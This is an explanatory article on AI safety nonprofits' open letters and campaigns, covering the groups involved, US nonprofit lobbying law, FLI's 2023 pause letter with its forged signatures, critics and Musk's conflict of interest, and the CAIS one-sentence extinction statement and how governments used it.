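# Open letters and joint campaigns by AI safety nonprofits for AI regulation and treaties

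## Who runs the campaigns and what tools they have

Since 2023 a small set of nonprofit organisations has campaigned for governments to restrict the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, known as frontier AI, and to agree treaties on them. These groups worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of them expect it to come from superintelligence, which is AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Their best-known tool is the open letter, a published text addressed to governments, companies or the public. Its influence depends on who signs it. The groups also draft bills, brief legislators, organise protests and pay for advertising and online video.

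Critics say these groups form an advocacy network that falsely presents itself as a source of neutral expertise. Judging that criticism requires knowing who the groups are, what the law allows them to do, and how they produce a letter with hundreds of prominent signatories.

### The organisers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, is the oldest of the groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started it in 2000 under another name to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that making such a system share human values would be a problem in itself, which researchers now call alignment. MIRI spent most of the next two decades working on it. Its leaders grew pessimistic about the research around 2020, and in 2023 the institute shifted much of its effort to public persuasion. It now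 wants all AI development to stop until someone solves alignment.

Two other groups, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and The Future Society, date from 2014. FLI is a US nonprofit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its remit also includes nuclear war and biological risk, according to its page *Our mission*. Volunteers ran it at first, and it now has more than 20 full-time staff, mostly in policy, outreach and grantmaking, according to its *About us*. Nicolas Miailhe co-founded The Future Society and incubated it at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to the United Nations University's profile *Nicolas Miailhe*. It works in the United States and Europe, and its method is closer to a think tank's. It advises governments on laws, standards and voluntary frameworks, according to *The Future Society*, a listing on the nonprofit job board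 Idealist.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) opened in San Francisco in 2022 under Dan Hendrycks. It does some advocacy, but its *About us* page puts research and training first, and it runs a computing cluster that supports about 20 research labs. Encode works almost entirely on politics, mostly US legislation, and has staff in San Francisco and Washington. Sneha Revanur founded it in July 2020 while in high school, according to Encode. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with Revanur, describes Encode as a youth group that grew to lead a coalition of family-first conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers.

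The remaining three are younger and have European roots. ControlAI was founded in 2023 and has offices in London and Washington, according to Built In's company profile *ControlAI*. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wants an international prohibition on superintelligence. ControlAI's *About Us* lists draft bills for the UK and the US, viral videos and efforts to persuade politicians among its methods, and its UK page has a tool for writing to one's member of parliament. PauseAI is a protest movement that Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023. Its first action was a demonstration outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. PauseAI's *About Us* names chapters from Canada to Kenya, all seeking a halt to frontier development until someone can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control. The French group EffiSciences set up the Paris-based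 Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in May 2024, according to CeSIA's page on the funding site Manifund. CeSIA's launch announcement described its mission as reducing AI risks through education and information, and its founders had begun with training camps and university courses.

Nearly all of this information comes from the groups themselves, so it is good evidence of what they want but weaker evidence of their influence.

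### What US law lets a nonprofit do

The legal form a US nonprofit chooses under the federal tax code determines how far it may go into politics. The restrictions generally tighten as the tax benefits grow, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment of Political* (2022). Three forms matter here.

| | 501(c)(3) public charity | 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation | Super PAC |
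|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying for or against laws | Within limits | Without limit, if it serves the group's purpose | Not its function |
| Election campaigning | Forbidden | Allowed, if it is not the primary activity | Unlimited, without coordination with candidates |
| Donors may deduct gifts from income tax | Yes | Generally no | No |
| Public learns donors' names | Generally no | Generally no | Yes |

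MIRI and The Future Society are 501(c)(3) organizations, and so is CAIS, according to its terms of use (Center for AI Safety, 2025). ControlAI's US arm is a 501(c)(4). In Britain, where these US tax categories do not apply, ControlAI is a private company limited by guarantee.

US charities can lobby under either of two limits. By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of what the charity does. Courts have never fixed a percentage, but one found lobbying substantial at roughly 16 to 20 percent of a group's spending, and another found that under five percent of a group's activities was not substantial. A charity can instead opt into a limit based on its spending. According to *Measuring lobbying activity*, from the US tax authority (the IRS), the charity may then spend on lobbying up to 20 percent of the first $500,000 that it spends on its exempt purposes in a year, 15 percent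 of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000, and 5 percent of everything above $1.5 million, with a ceiling of $1 million. Only a quarter of this allowance may go on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators. Political Law Briefing (2026) gives the same percentages.

A charity that spends $10 million a year may spend $650,000 of it on lobbying, including up to $162,500 on grassroots lobbying. The total allowance is $225,000 for the first $1.5 million of spending ($100,000 plus $75,000 plus $50,000) and 5 percent of the other $8.5 million, or $425,000. If the charity's only lobbying is $300,000 of advertisements asking viewers to tell their senators to vote for an AI bill, it stays within the total limit but exceeds the grassroots limit by $137,500. It owes a 25 percent tax on the excess, or $34,375. It would owe no tax if it had spent the same $300,000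 on meetings with senators' staff. The charity could afford the tax for one year, but four such years in a row would end its tax exemption, because a charity loses its exemption when its total or grassroots lobbying exceeds 150 percent of the relevant limit over a four-year period.

The ceiling restricts large organisations most. A charity reaches it at $17 million of spending, and one that spends $100 million has the same limit. Congress set the ceiling in 1976 and did not index it to inflation.

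Lobbying, however, covers only attempts to influence legislation. It generally excludes asking a government department to write a regulation, as well as nonpartisan analysis of a bill without advocating a vote. An open letter that warns of a danger or asks companies to change course should therefore use little or none of a charity's lobbying allowance, while one that urges Congress to pass a particular bill would count against it. This is probably part of why open letters appeal to charities.

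The formula does not apply to a 501(c)(4). Lobbying can be its only activity, and it may also support or oppose candidates as long as that is not its primary activity. There is no settled way to measure "primary". The Joint Committee on Taxation describes the possibility that a group could put up to half its spending into campaign work and still claim to qualify. The drawback is that donors cannot take an income-tax deduction for their gifts.

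Some charities therefore have a sister organization. The charity collects tax-deductible gifts for research and education, while a 501(c)(4) with a similar name, and often some of the same directors, does the lobbying. CAIS's is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Overlapping boards are legal, and the two organizations are generally treated as legally separate if they are incorporated separately, keep separate books, and each pay a fair market price for any offices or services they share. Because the names are similar, readers can easily miss which organization is speaking and which donors paid.

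The Supreme Court's decision in Citizens United (2010) allowed corporations, including nonprofits, to spend without limit on election advertising that they do not coordinate with candidates. A super PAC is a political committee that exists to raise and spend such money, and it reports its donors to the Federal Election Commission. A charity may not set up a political committee for campaign work, but its directors may do so privately if they use none of the charity's resources.

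### Letters before 2023

Scientists wrote open letters about human extinction long before those letters concerned AI. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto in London that Albert Einstein had signed days before his death. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and urged governments to admit publicly that such a war could not serve their purposes. The eleven signatories, most of them Nobel laureates, had widely differing politics. The manifesto contained no draft treaty, and its most lasting result was the Pugwash Conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists could meet and talk from 1957 onward.

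FLI began using open letters in January 2015, when its conference in Puerto Rico led to one calling for safe and beneficial AI, with a research agenda attached. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that more than 8,000 people had signed it. A second letter that July opposed autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision, and 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed it. In January 2017, another FLI conference, at Asilomar in California, produced the Asilomar Principles, 23 statements on research, ethics and long-term risk that several thousand researchers endorsed.

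The results were mixed. More than a dozen other groups published their own principles after Asilomar. On weapons, Belfield judged that the researchers had helped put the subject firmly on the international agenda but had not won a ban. Belfield worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and so was sympathetic to the researchers, which makes the judgment that they had not won a ban more believable.

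The clearest success in the same survey was a different type of letter, one from employees to their own company. In April 2018, some 3,000 Google employees signed a protest against Project Maven, the company's AI work for the US Defense Department, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The signers had leverage because AI specialists were scarce and a company that lost them could not easily replace them. Most people who sign a letter to a government have no such leverage and depend on officials believing what they say.

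Belfield draws on the work of political scientist Mai'a Cross to explain when experts are believed. Expert groups do best when an issue is prominent but uncertain and they have access to decision-makers. They also do better when they get involved early, while policy is still a technical matter, are more united than their opponents, and have good data and goals that fit existing institutions. Belfield thought AI researchers met these conditions in 2020 and warned that their opportunity might shrink as the subject became more political.

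### How an open letter is made

Organisers start by drafting the text, which is usually short. They write for people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous, or about whether present harms deserve more attention than future ones. These people can support the same demand for incompatible reasons, so drafters tend to state the demand without giving reasons for it.

Next they approach well-known people in private. The first names matter most, because later invitees look at who has already signed. Signers then recruit others. Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, helped gather names for the 2025 call for international red lines, which are uses or behaviours of AI that states would ban.

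Organisers commonly send reporters the text and the list of signers under embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, so that many outlets have time to call the signers and carry the story at once. The firm Apollo Strategic Communications helped to prepare and moderate the press conference for the red-lines call. There is nothing improper in this, but organisers have normally worked for months on a letter that seems to come spontaneously from the scientific community.

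After the launch, organisers often open the letter to anyone who fills in a form, which raises the count but lets in duplicates and impostors. The Future of Life Institute checks each signer's email address, filters out spam and repeats, and has a member of its vetting team review the entry. Signers marked "verified" have also either been in direct contact with the institute or acknowledged their signature publicly. These checks help establish that a real person signed, but not that the person knows the subject, so a total in the tens of thousands is poor evidence of what experts think. The first few dozen names are better evidence, although the organisers chose whom to ask.

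### Strong demands and broad lists

Every clause that drafters add gives somebody a reason to refuse to sign. Someone may accept that AI could be dangerous but reject a pause, or accept a pause but reject a treaty. The drawback of a mild text is that a minister can agree with all of it and do nothing.

The trade-off most affects people with a position to protect, such as company executives and serving officials. It explains much less about public sign-ups. FLI lists 2,672 signatures on a 2024 letter that asked world leaders for long-term thinking about several threats, and 134,015 on its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which demands far more. Promotion and timing presumably account for much of that gap, but the sharper demand may also have given people more reason to sign.

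The demands of the campaigns fall on a rough scale:

1. Acknowledge a risk. Signers agree that a danger is real and deserves attention, and commit themselves to no policy.
2. Build the means to slow down. Governments and companies prepare the technical and legal machinery for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI progress, without yet using it. MIRI's 2025 research agenda for an "off switch" belongs here.
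3. Pause. Developers halt a named kind of work for a set time or until stated conditions hold.
4. Prohibit conditionally. A ban stands until its conditions for repeal come true. The Statement on Superintelligence sets two, broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.
5. Sign a treaty. States bind one another, whether to a general limit or to specific red lines.

The third step, a pause for a fixed time, differs only slightly from the fourth, a conditional prohibition. The pause ends unless somebody extends it, while the prohibition requires developers to justify starting again. The fifth step, a treaty, is a different kind of measure because it concerns who is bound rather than how much must stop. A treaty against a few extreme uses could restrict companies less than a six-month pause would.

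## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

In late March 2023, within weeks of OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". Work on weaker systems could continue, and companies could keep selling their existing ones.

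During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors overseeing the work. Any system that followed the protocols had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. FLI did not say how a lab would show it had met this standard.

FLI made much of its case by asking whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, whether companies should automate every job, including the fulfilling ones, and whether people should build nonhuman minds that might replace them and risk losing control of civilisation. It also quoted OpenAI, which had recently written that "at some point" new systems might need independent review before training, and that the leading developers might have to limit the growth of their computing power. FLI said that point had arrived.

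The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign it.

### The signatures, real and false

Kahn (2023), reporting for Fortune on 29 March, counted more than 1,100 signers, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of the AI company Stability AI. Some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed, according to Vice, but nobody from OpenAI did. Reuters's *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 signers by 31 March, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed more than 20,000 in April. FLI's *As Six-Month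 Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) put the count above 30,000 in September. Growth then nearly stopped, and the counter on the letter's page stood at 31,810 in August 2026.

Some of the earliest signatures were fake. Vice reported that impostors had signed as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that the names of Bill Gates and the rapper Ja Rule also appeared, and FLI's Anthony Aguirre confirmed to that outlet that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake. Altman's was the most misleading because it made him seem to be asking his own company to stop work.

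FLI said that somebody had shared the letter on social media while it was still under embargo, and that others had then maliciously added fake names. It removed the fakes and stopped displaying new signatures until it had checked each one. It also told Vice that it had verified all the signatories through direct communication, which can only be true of the list after the fakes were removed.

### What FLI asked of governments

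One paragraph of the letter covered what governments should build. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (12 April 2023) expanded it into seven recommendations. It recommended that governments require independent auditors to certify general-purpose models before release. It also recommended that they make access to large amounts of specialised computing power conditional on a risk assessment, oblige chip and cloud suppliers to check who their customers are, and regulate chips so that the firmware can alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. Each country would have an AI agency with the power to decide which systems it oversees.

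The requests included making developers of general-purpose systems strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for harm to people and property. Models should carry hidden watermarks so that their owners can act against leakers, as Meta's LLaMA model had leaked online that March. Governments should fund more technical safety research and reserve at least 25 percent of the resources of any new national AI lab for it. The last request was for standards to help people tell real content from synthetic content, and for laws that require chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

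The seven requests do not include a legal moratorium, which the letter had named as the fallback. FLI made the requests two weeks after the letter's launch, "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call," and admitted that governments might not be able to carry them all out within six months.

### Why people signed a demand they doubted

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signers why they had signed and what they hoped would come of it. They emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public and nearly every early signer from MIT. FLI had personally approached hundreds of researchers in the weeks before the letter's publication, so this group consisted largely of people it had chosen. The students received 37 contributions from 143 emails and spoke with 21 signers. They also used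 two online forms to collect ratings from 1 to 5 on statements such as "I believe that an AI Moratorium will happen."

Almost none of the respondents signed with much hope that a six-month pause would happen. Several thought a pause was unrealistic or the wrong step. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signer had not read the whole text. A large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. They worried about misinformation, scams, lost jobs, people growing attached to chatbots, and a few companies gaining too much power.

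They signed anyway, mostly to draw attention. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a firm that slows down alone falls behind. The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted to reach regulators and said that a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Joe Kwon, who works on making models more reliable, said he would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed. The respondents agreed that development was moving too fast and that governments could not leave AI entirely to the market.

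The paper was coursework that had not been peer-reviewed, and about three-quarters of the people the students approached did not contribute. Signers with reservations may have been more willing to explain themselves, which would exaggerate the dissent. The paper's figure of 50,000 signatures is also far above FLI's own count. Still, its main finding is hard to explain by bias alone, because FLI had invited these signers and they had the least reason to disown the letter.

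Some of these people signed the letter without supporting its demand. A signature is therefore decent evidence that the signer thought AI was moving too fast and wanted others to notice, but weak evidence that they wanted a six-month pause, and weaker evidence that they feared extinction. The Future of Life Institute accepted part of this within days, writing that signers did not have to agree with the letter "a hundred percent". Journalists and politicians who cite the number of signatures rarely see that qualification.

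### Hype and present harms

The sharpest early criticism came from researchers whom FLI had cited in support. The letter's first citation is "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied on 31 March in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They argued that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" lead people to trust the software's output too much by exaggerating what it can do, and that they shift responsibility from the companies to the machines. They also wrote that FLI had passed over harms already under way: worker exploitation, the taking of data without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They blamed longtermism, a school of ethics that gives great weight to people who may live in the far future.

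The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan answered each of FLI's questions with a present problem in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. FLI feared floods of propaganda, but they argued that text is already cheap to produce and hard to distribute, and that people relying on wrong answers is a more common danger. The news site CNET had found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles it had drafted with an automated tool. In response to FLI's fear that all jobs would be lost, they pointed to companies already using artists' work without payment. On the loss of control of civilisation, they noted that users could already trick chatbots into leaking confidential details. Kapoor and Narayanan called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that advertises the product it attacks, and expected it to help companies justify keeping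 their models closed to outside researchers.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Reuters that people should take short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper does not imply that its authors endorse the letter. The institute said it had supported measures against present harms, including the EU's AI Act and action by the US Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI. It also conceded that it might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive.

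The critics were partly right that FLI neglected present harms. Its requests for watermarking, auditing and liability do address some of them, and the DAIR statement itself endorses the watermarking. But neither the letter nor the policy paper proposes anything for the badly paid workers who filter training data, or for the artists. The complaint that FLI was using up scarce attention is harder to settle. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". That is a claim about what legislators would otherwise have done, and none of the critics offered evidence for it. The signers' interviews count somewhat against it, since many of them had signed because of the same harms that the critics listed. The charge of hype concerned the systems of early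 2023, so it cannot settle how dangerous later ones would be.

### The line at GPT-4 and the six months

The letter's threshold, systems "more powerful than GPT-4", was hard to apply. Mitchell told Reuters it was unclear what counted as more powerful, and Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune (2023). The Future of Life Institute answered that most researchers accept the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for a model's power. A pause could therefore apply to training runs above a set amount of computation, known as a compute threshold.

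Defining the limit by GPT-4's training computation is sound in principle, but in March 2023 only OpenAI knew what that figure was. OpenAI had not disclosed it, so FLI had to use an outside estimate in its policy paper. Compliance would also have been hard to verify. Chips that report large training runs were still something FLI wanted governments to arrange, so a lab that joined the pause would have had to trust its rivals' claims that they had paused too.

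The Future of Life Institute (FLI) never derived the six-month figure from anything. It used the figure to reassure people who feared that other countries would catch up, since half a year was too short for that. It also admitted that the work to be done in the pause would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The two statements are compatible, but together they suggest that the pause would either end with the work unfinished or continue past six months. The letter's words "at least" allowed for an extension, and by April FLI was describing a pause that would last until labs had protocols to ensure safety beyond a reasonable doubt, which has no end date and comes close to a conditional ban.

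Kapoor and Narayanan doubted that anyone could contain the technology, because language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, the know-how was already widespread, and a compressed version of LLaMA could run on a laptop. This is a good argument against recalling existing models, but a weaker one against the pause FLI proposed, which covered only the largest new training runs. Those runs needed thousands of specialised chips for months.

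FLI also had a precedent for a pause. In the 1970s, biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until a 1975 conference at Asilomar agreed on rules for them. Those biologists were pausing their own work, whereas no one from the company furthest ahead in AI signed FLI's letter.

### The view that it asked too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI did not sign the letter and argued in an essay published that same week that a six-month pause was far too little. He wrote that nobody was ready to build smarter-than-human AI safely, or on course to become much readier in six months. He wanted all large training runs shut down everywhere, with no time limit. He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent such runs.

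His point about campaigning can be considered separately from his forecast. He argued that such a large demand can succeed only if politicians believe that carrying on as usual will kill their own children. A campaigner who believes this should therefore tell them so, rather than open with a request that sounds easier to grant. If he is right about the danger, a mild letter misses the chance to warn people while they are listening.

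The best reply comes from James Koppel, one of the signers whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed. Koppel largely shared Yudkowsky's fear and thought nobody should build systems beyond GPT-4 if they carried even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity. He signed the milder text because it aimed to "get as many people on board as possible with some common ground". The other interviews support his view that a milder text would attract more signers, since most of the people who gave the letter its credibility would presumably have refused to sign Yudkowsky's version. Whether broad support was worth more than candour depends on what the signatures achieved. FLI later moved somewhat closer to Yudkowsky's position when it called in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence.

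### Musk's signature as a test

Some critics argued that the letter set its limit at GPT-4 for commercial reasons. GPT-4 was OpenAI's model, so a pause on anything stronger would stop OpenAI from advancing while others caught up. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* makes this charge and points out that many signers worked for other companies. FLI's policy paper estimated that training GPT-4 took about eight times as much computation as training the next-largest model. This gives the charge some support, because competitors would have had plenty of room to advance below the limit.

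The charge fits Musk better than any other signer. He had co-founded OpenAI and left it in 2018 on poor terms. On 9 March 2023, 13 days before the date on the letter, he became the director of a new Nevada company called X.AI, according to a business filing described in eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. By April he had reportedly bought thousands of processors and hired engineers for an AI project at Twitter (Dawn, *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company*, 2023). He announced xAI in July, when the proposed six months still had more than two months left (Pastis, *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.'*, 2023). The pause would not have slowed him, because he had no model anywhere near GPT-4.

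OpenAI's lawyer raised this in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against the company came to trial. Asked why he had not disclosed his own AI company, Musk said it was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. The same account says he signed shortly before he incorporated xAI, while the Nevada filing suggests he incorporated it first. FLI collected names for weeks before publication, so the order is uncertain, but the two events were at most weeks apart. *Musk v. Altman live updates*, from ABC7 News, reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, also told the lawyers that Musk was building a company "in the exact same space" despite the risks he described.

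Some evidence points the other way, because Musk's concern is much older than xAI. In January 2015 he pledged $10 million to FLI for research on keeping AI beneficial (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). People can also fear a technology and still want to be the one who builds it. Musk said roughly this in court when he explained why he started OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. If he did hope to gain on OpenAI, it did not work. xAI was worth about $250 billion when his rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026, compared with $852 billion for OpenAI, according to TIME (2026).

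Musk was also a donor to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which wrote the letter. PC Gamer noted in *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* that his foundation gave FLI €3,531,696 in 2021, more than any other donor FLI listed that year. Fortune (2022) reported a gift of $4 million, probably the same money, and described Musk as an adviser to the institute. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and that it was "not about one company". On its *Finances* page, FLI names the programmer Vitalik Buterin as its largest donor "by far" and denies that donors influence its positions, except for Jaan Tallinn, who sits on the board. These denials come from FLI, though no outside evidence contradicts them.

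Musk called publicly for restraint without disclosing that he was preparing to compete. That is a fair criticism of him, though it does not establish why he signed. The criticism is harder to apply to the other signers. Almost none of the people in the MIT interviews expected a pause, so few of them could have planned to profit from one. But the interviewees were mostly academics, so the interviews reveal little about executives such as Mostaque, whose companies stood to gain.

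### No pause, but a great deal of attention

No lab paused, and no government imposed the moratorium that the letter had called for if labs refused. On 30 May the Future of Life Institute (2023) conceded that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and that competition had if anything intensified. Reiner thought companies might have rushed even faster without the letter, but added that it was impossible to know.

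The letter had a clear effect on the press. News organisations around the world covered it within days, included its critics' views, and returned to it months later, as in MIT Technology Review's *What's changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago?* (2023).

Political attention to extinction risk also grew that spring, and the best evidence comes from critics of that emphasis. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) called 2023 the year in which extinction risk "went mainstream" and noted that 10 Downing Street and a White House strategy document had both mentioned it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan thought the emphasis misguided and had no reason to flatter FLI. But they were describing attention to extinction risk in general, and the letter was only one possible cause. ChatGPT had been public since the previous November, GPT-4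 had just appeared, and several prominent researchers were issuing their own warnings.

FLI claims more for the letter, saying that it "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". Apart from the timing, there is little evidence for this. FLI's most specific claim is that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, used the letter to press member states for faster progress on ethical principles for AI. Those principles already existed, so at most the letter added urgency. Senator Chuck Schumer's website carries a written statement by Tegmark, which is evidence that policymakers in Washington were willing to listen to FLI. But the statement also lists a decade of earlier work with governments, so the letter may not be the reason.

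There is therefore strong evidence that the letter won publicity, moderate evidence that it helped bring extreme risks to politicians' attention, and weak evidence that it changed any particular law. The executives it was aimed at became more willing to discuss the danger in public. Altman had found the pause letter too vague, but two months later he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction, which did not ask him to stop any work.

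## The 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its statement on 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter. The full text is one sentence of 22 words. In it, the signers call reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" that belongs "alongside" work on other dangers to whole societies, and they give pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The sentence mentions no law, deadline or company, and its signers do not promise to do anything.

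### Why one sentence

David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had the idea for a one-sentence statement, which he thought would draw broader agreement than another long letter. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, gave the New York Times the same reason. He wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the particular dangers and remedies, and he thought a list of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the signers stopped at 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it.

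The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also wanted to make experts' concern public, which a list of policies would not have done. On the page hosting its *Statement on AI Risk*, CAIS says that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. If 50 researchers at a company each worry in private, each may keep quiet for fear of being the only one. A public list of names removes that reason for silence, so the names matter more than the text for this purpose. Hendrycks told the Times that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such fears only in private.

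The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war still gives officials a rough idea of how much effort the signers want, though not of what they want done, because governments already spend heavily on both and have built international institutions to deal with them. In the comments under *Statement on AI Extinction*, the post that announced the text to the effective altruism community, one participant argued against using the ozone layer instead, because that comparison would have made the problem look "trivially easy". The word "alongside" is also loose enough that people can sign whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or think it likely.

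### Who signed, and what their signatures prove

Roose counted more than 350 signers at the launch, among them more than 100 professors of AI. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said they came from more than two dozen countries, including China and Russia. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives no total but states that CAIS checked the names by email confirmation or personal contact, a sensible precaution after the forged signatures on the pause letter.

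CAIS first showed the text to a few prominent experts, according to Roose. One was Geoffrey Hinton, who had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and had left Google that month to speak more freely. Employees at several of the major AI companies then signed the statement. By the launch, the chief executives of three leading developers had also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership did. Other signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and specialists in climate, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

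The executives could sign the statement because it did not require their companies to change anything, whereas the pause letter would have required OpenAI to stop training its next model. A week before the statement, Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international body for AI like the one that inspects nuclear programmes. He and a professor who wanted a moratorium could both sign the sentence honestly, each reading it as support for his or her own proposal.

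CAIS gave up specific commitments and policy demands to get those signatures. Nobody can check whether a company treats extinction as a "global priority", so a signer can't be caught breaking his word. Campaigners also can't cite the list as support for licences, audits or a treaty, because the signers endorsed none of these. The statement ranks lowest on the scale of demands described earlier.

The statement's brevity made each signature more informative. Several signers of the pause letter disagreed with much of it, but it is hard to sign a single sentence while rejecting most of it. A name on the CAIS list is therefore good evidence that the person takes the risk of extinction seriously, though not of how likely they think extinction is. Readers also cannot tell from the list how common the view is among researchers, because CAIS chose whom to approach first. A survey is better for that.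 Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, mention one in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent probability to human-level AI leading to outcomes such as human extinction.

### What governments did with the sentence

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen (2023) read the whole sentence to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September, crediting it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts. She then said Europe should adopt the AI Act quickly, help create a global panel on AI modelled on the one that summarises climate science for governments, and guide innovation responsibly.

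She used the statement, but its effect on her policy is unclear. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, so the statement cannot have prompted it. The global panel was a newer idea, but she justified it by the climate panel's record. In the same part of the speech, she offered European start-ups time on the EU's supercomputers to train AI models. The statement named no measure, so it was easier to use alongside that offer than a text asking governments to slow AI down would have been.

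British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that "the government is looking very carefully at this", according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter the following week. By October his government was preparing an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted the attending countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", and that the draft communiqué singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. *Update on the UK AI Summit and the UK's Plans* describes a speech late that month in which Sunak warned that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the "most unlikely but extreme cases", and then quoted the CAIS sentence.

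The summit took place on 1 and 2 November. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the attending countries agreed to a declaration that recognised the opportunities and risks of AI and the need to work together on the safety of frontier models. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but does not mention extinction. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the summit had brought long-term risks to the forefront of the discussion, with some controversy.

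Sunak answered the statement within days and repeated it before the summit. The only evidence that he would not have held the summit without it is the order of events, and politicians already had other reasons to take an interest. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris earlier in May to discuss regulation, and Altman had testified to the Senate. The public was also already worried, since CAIS's press release cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future.

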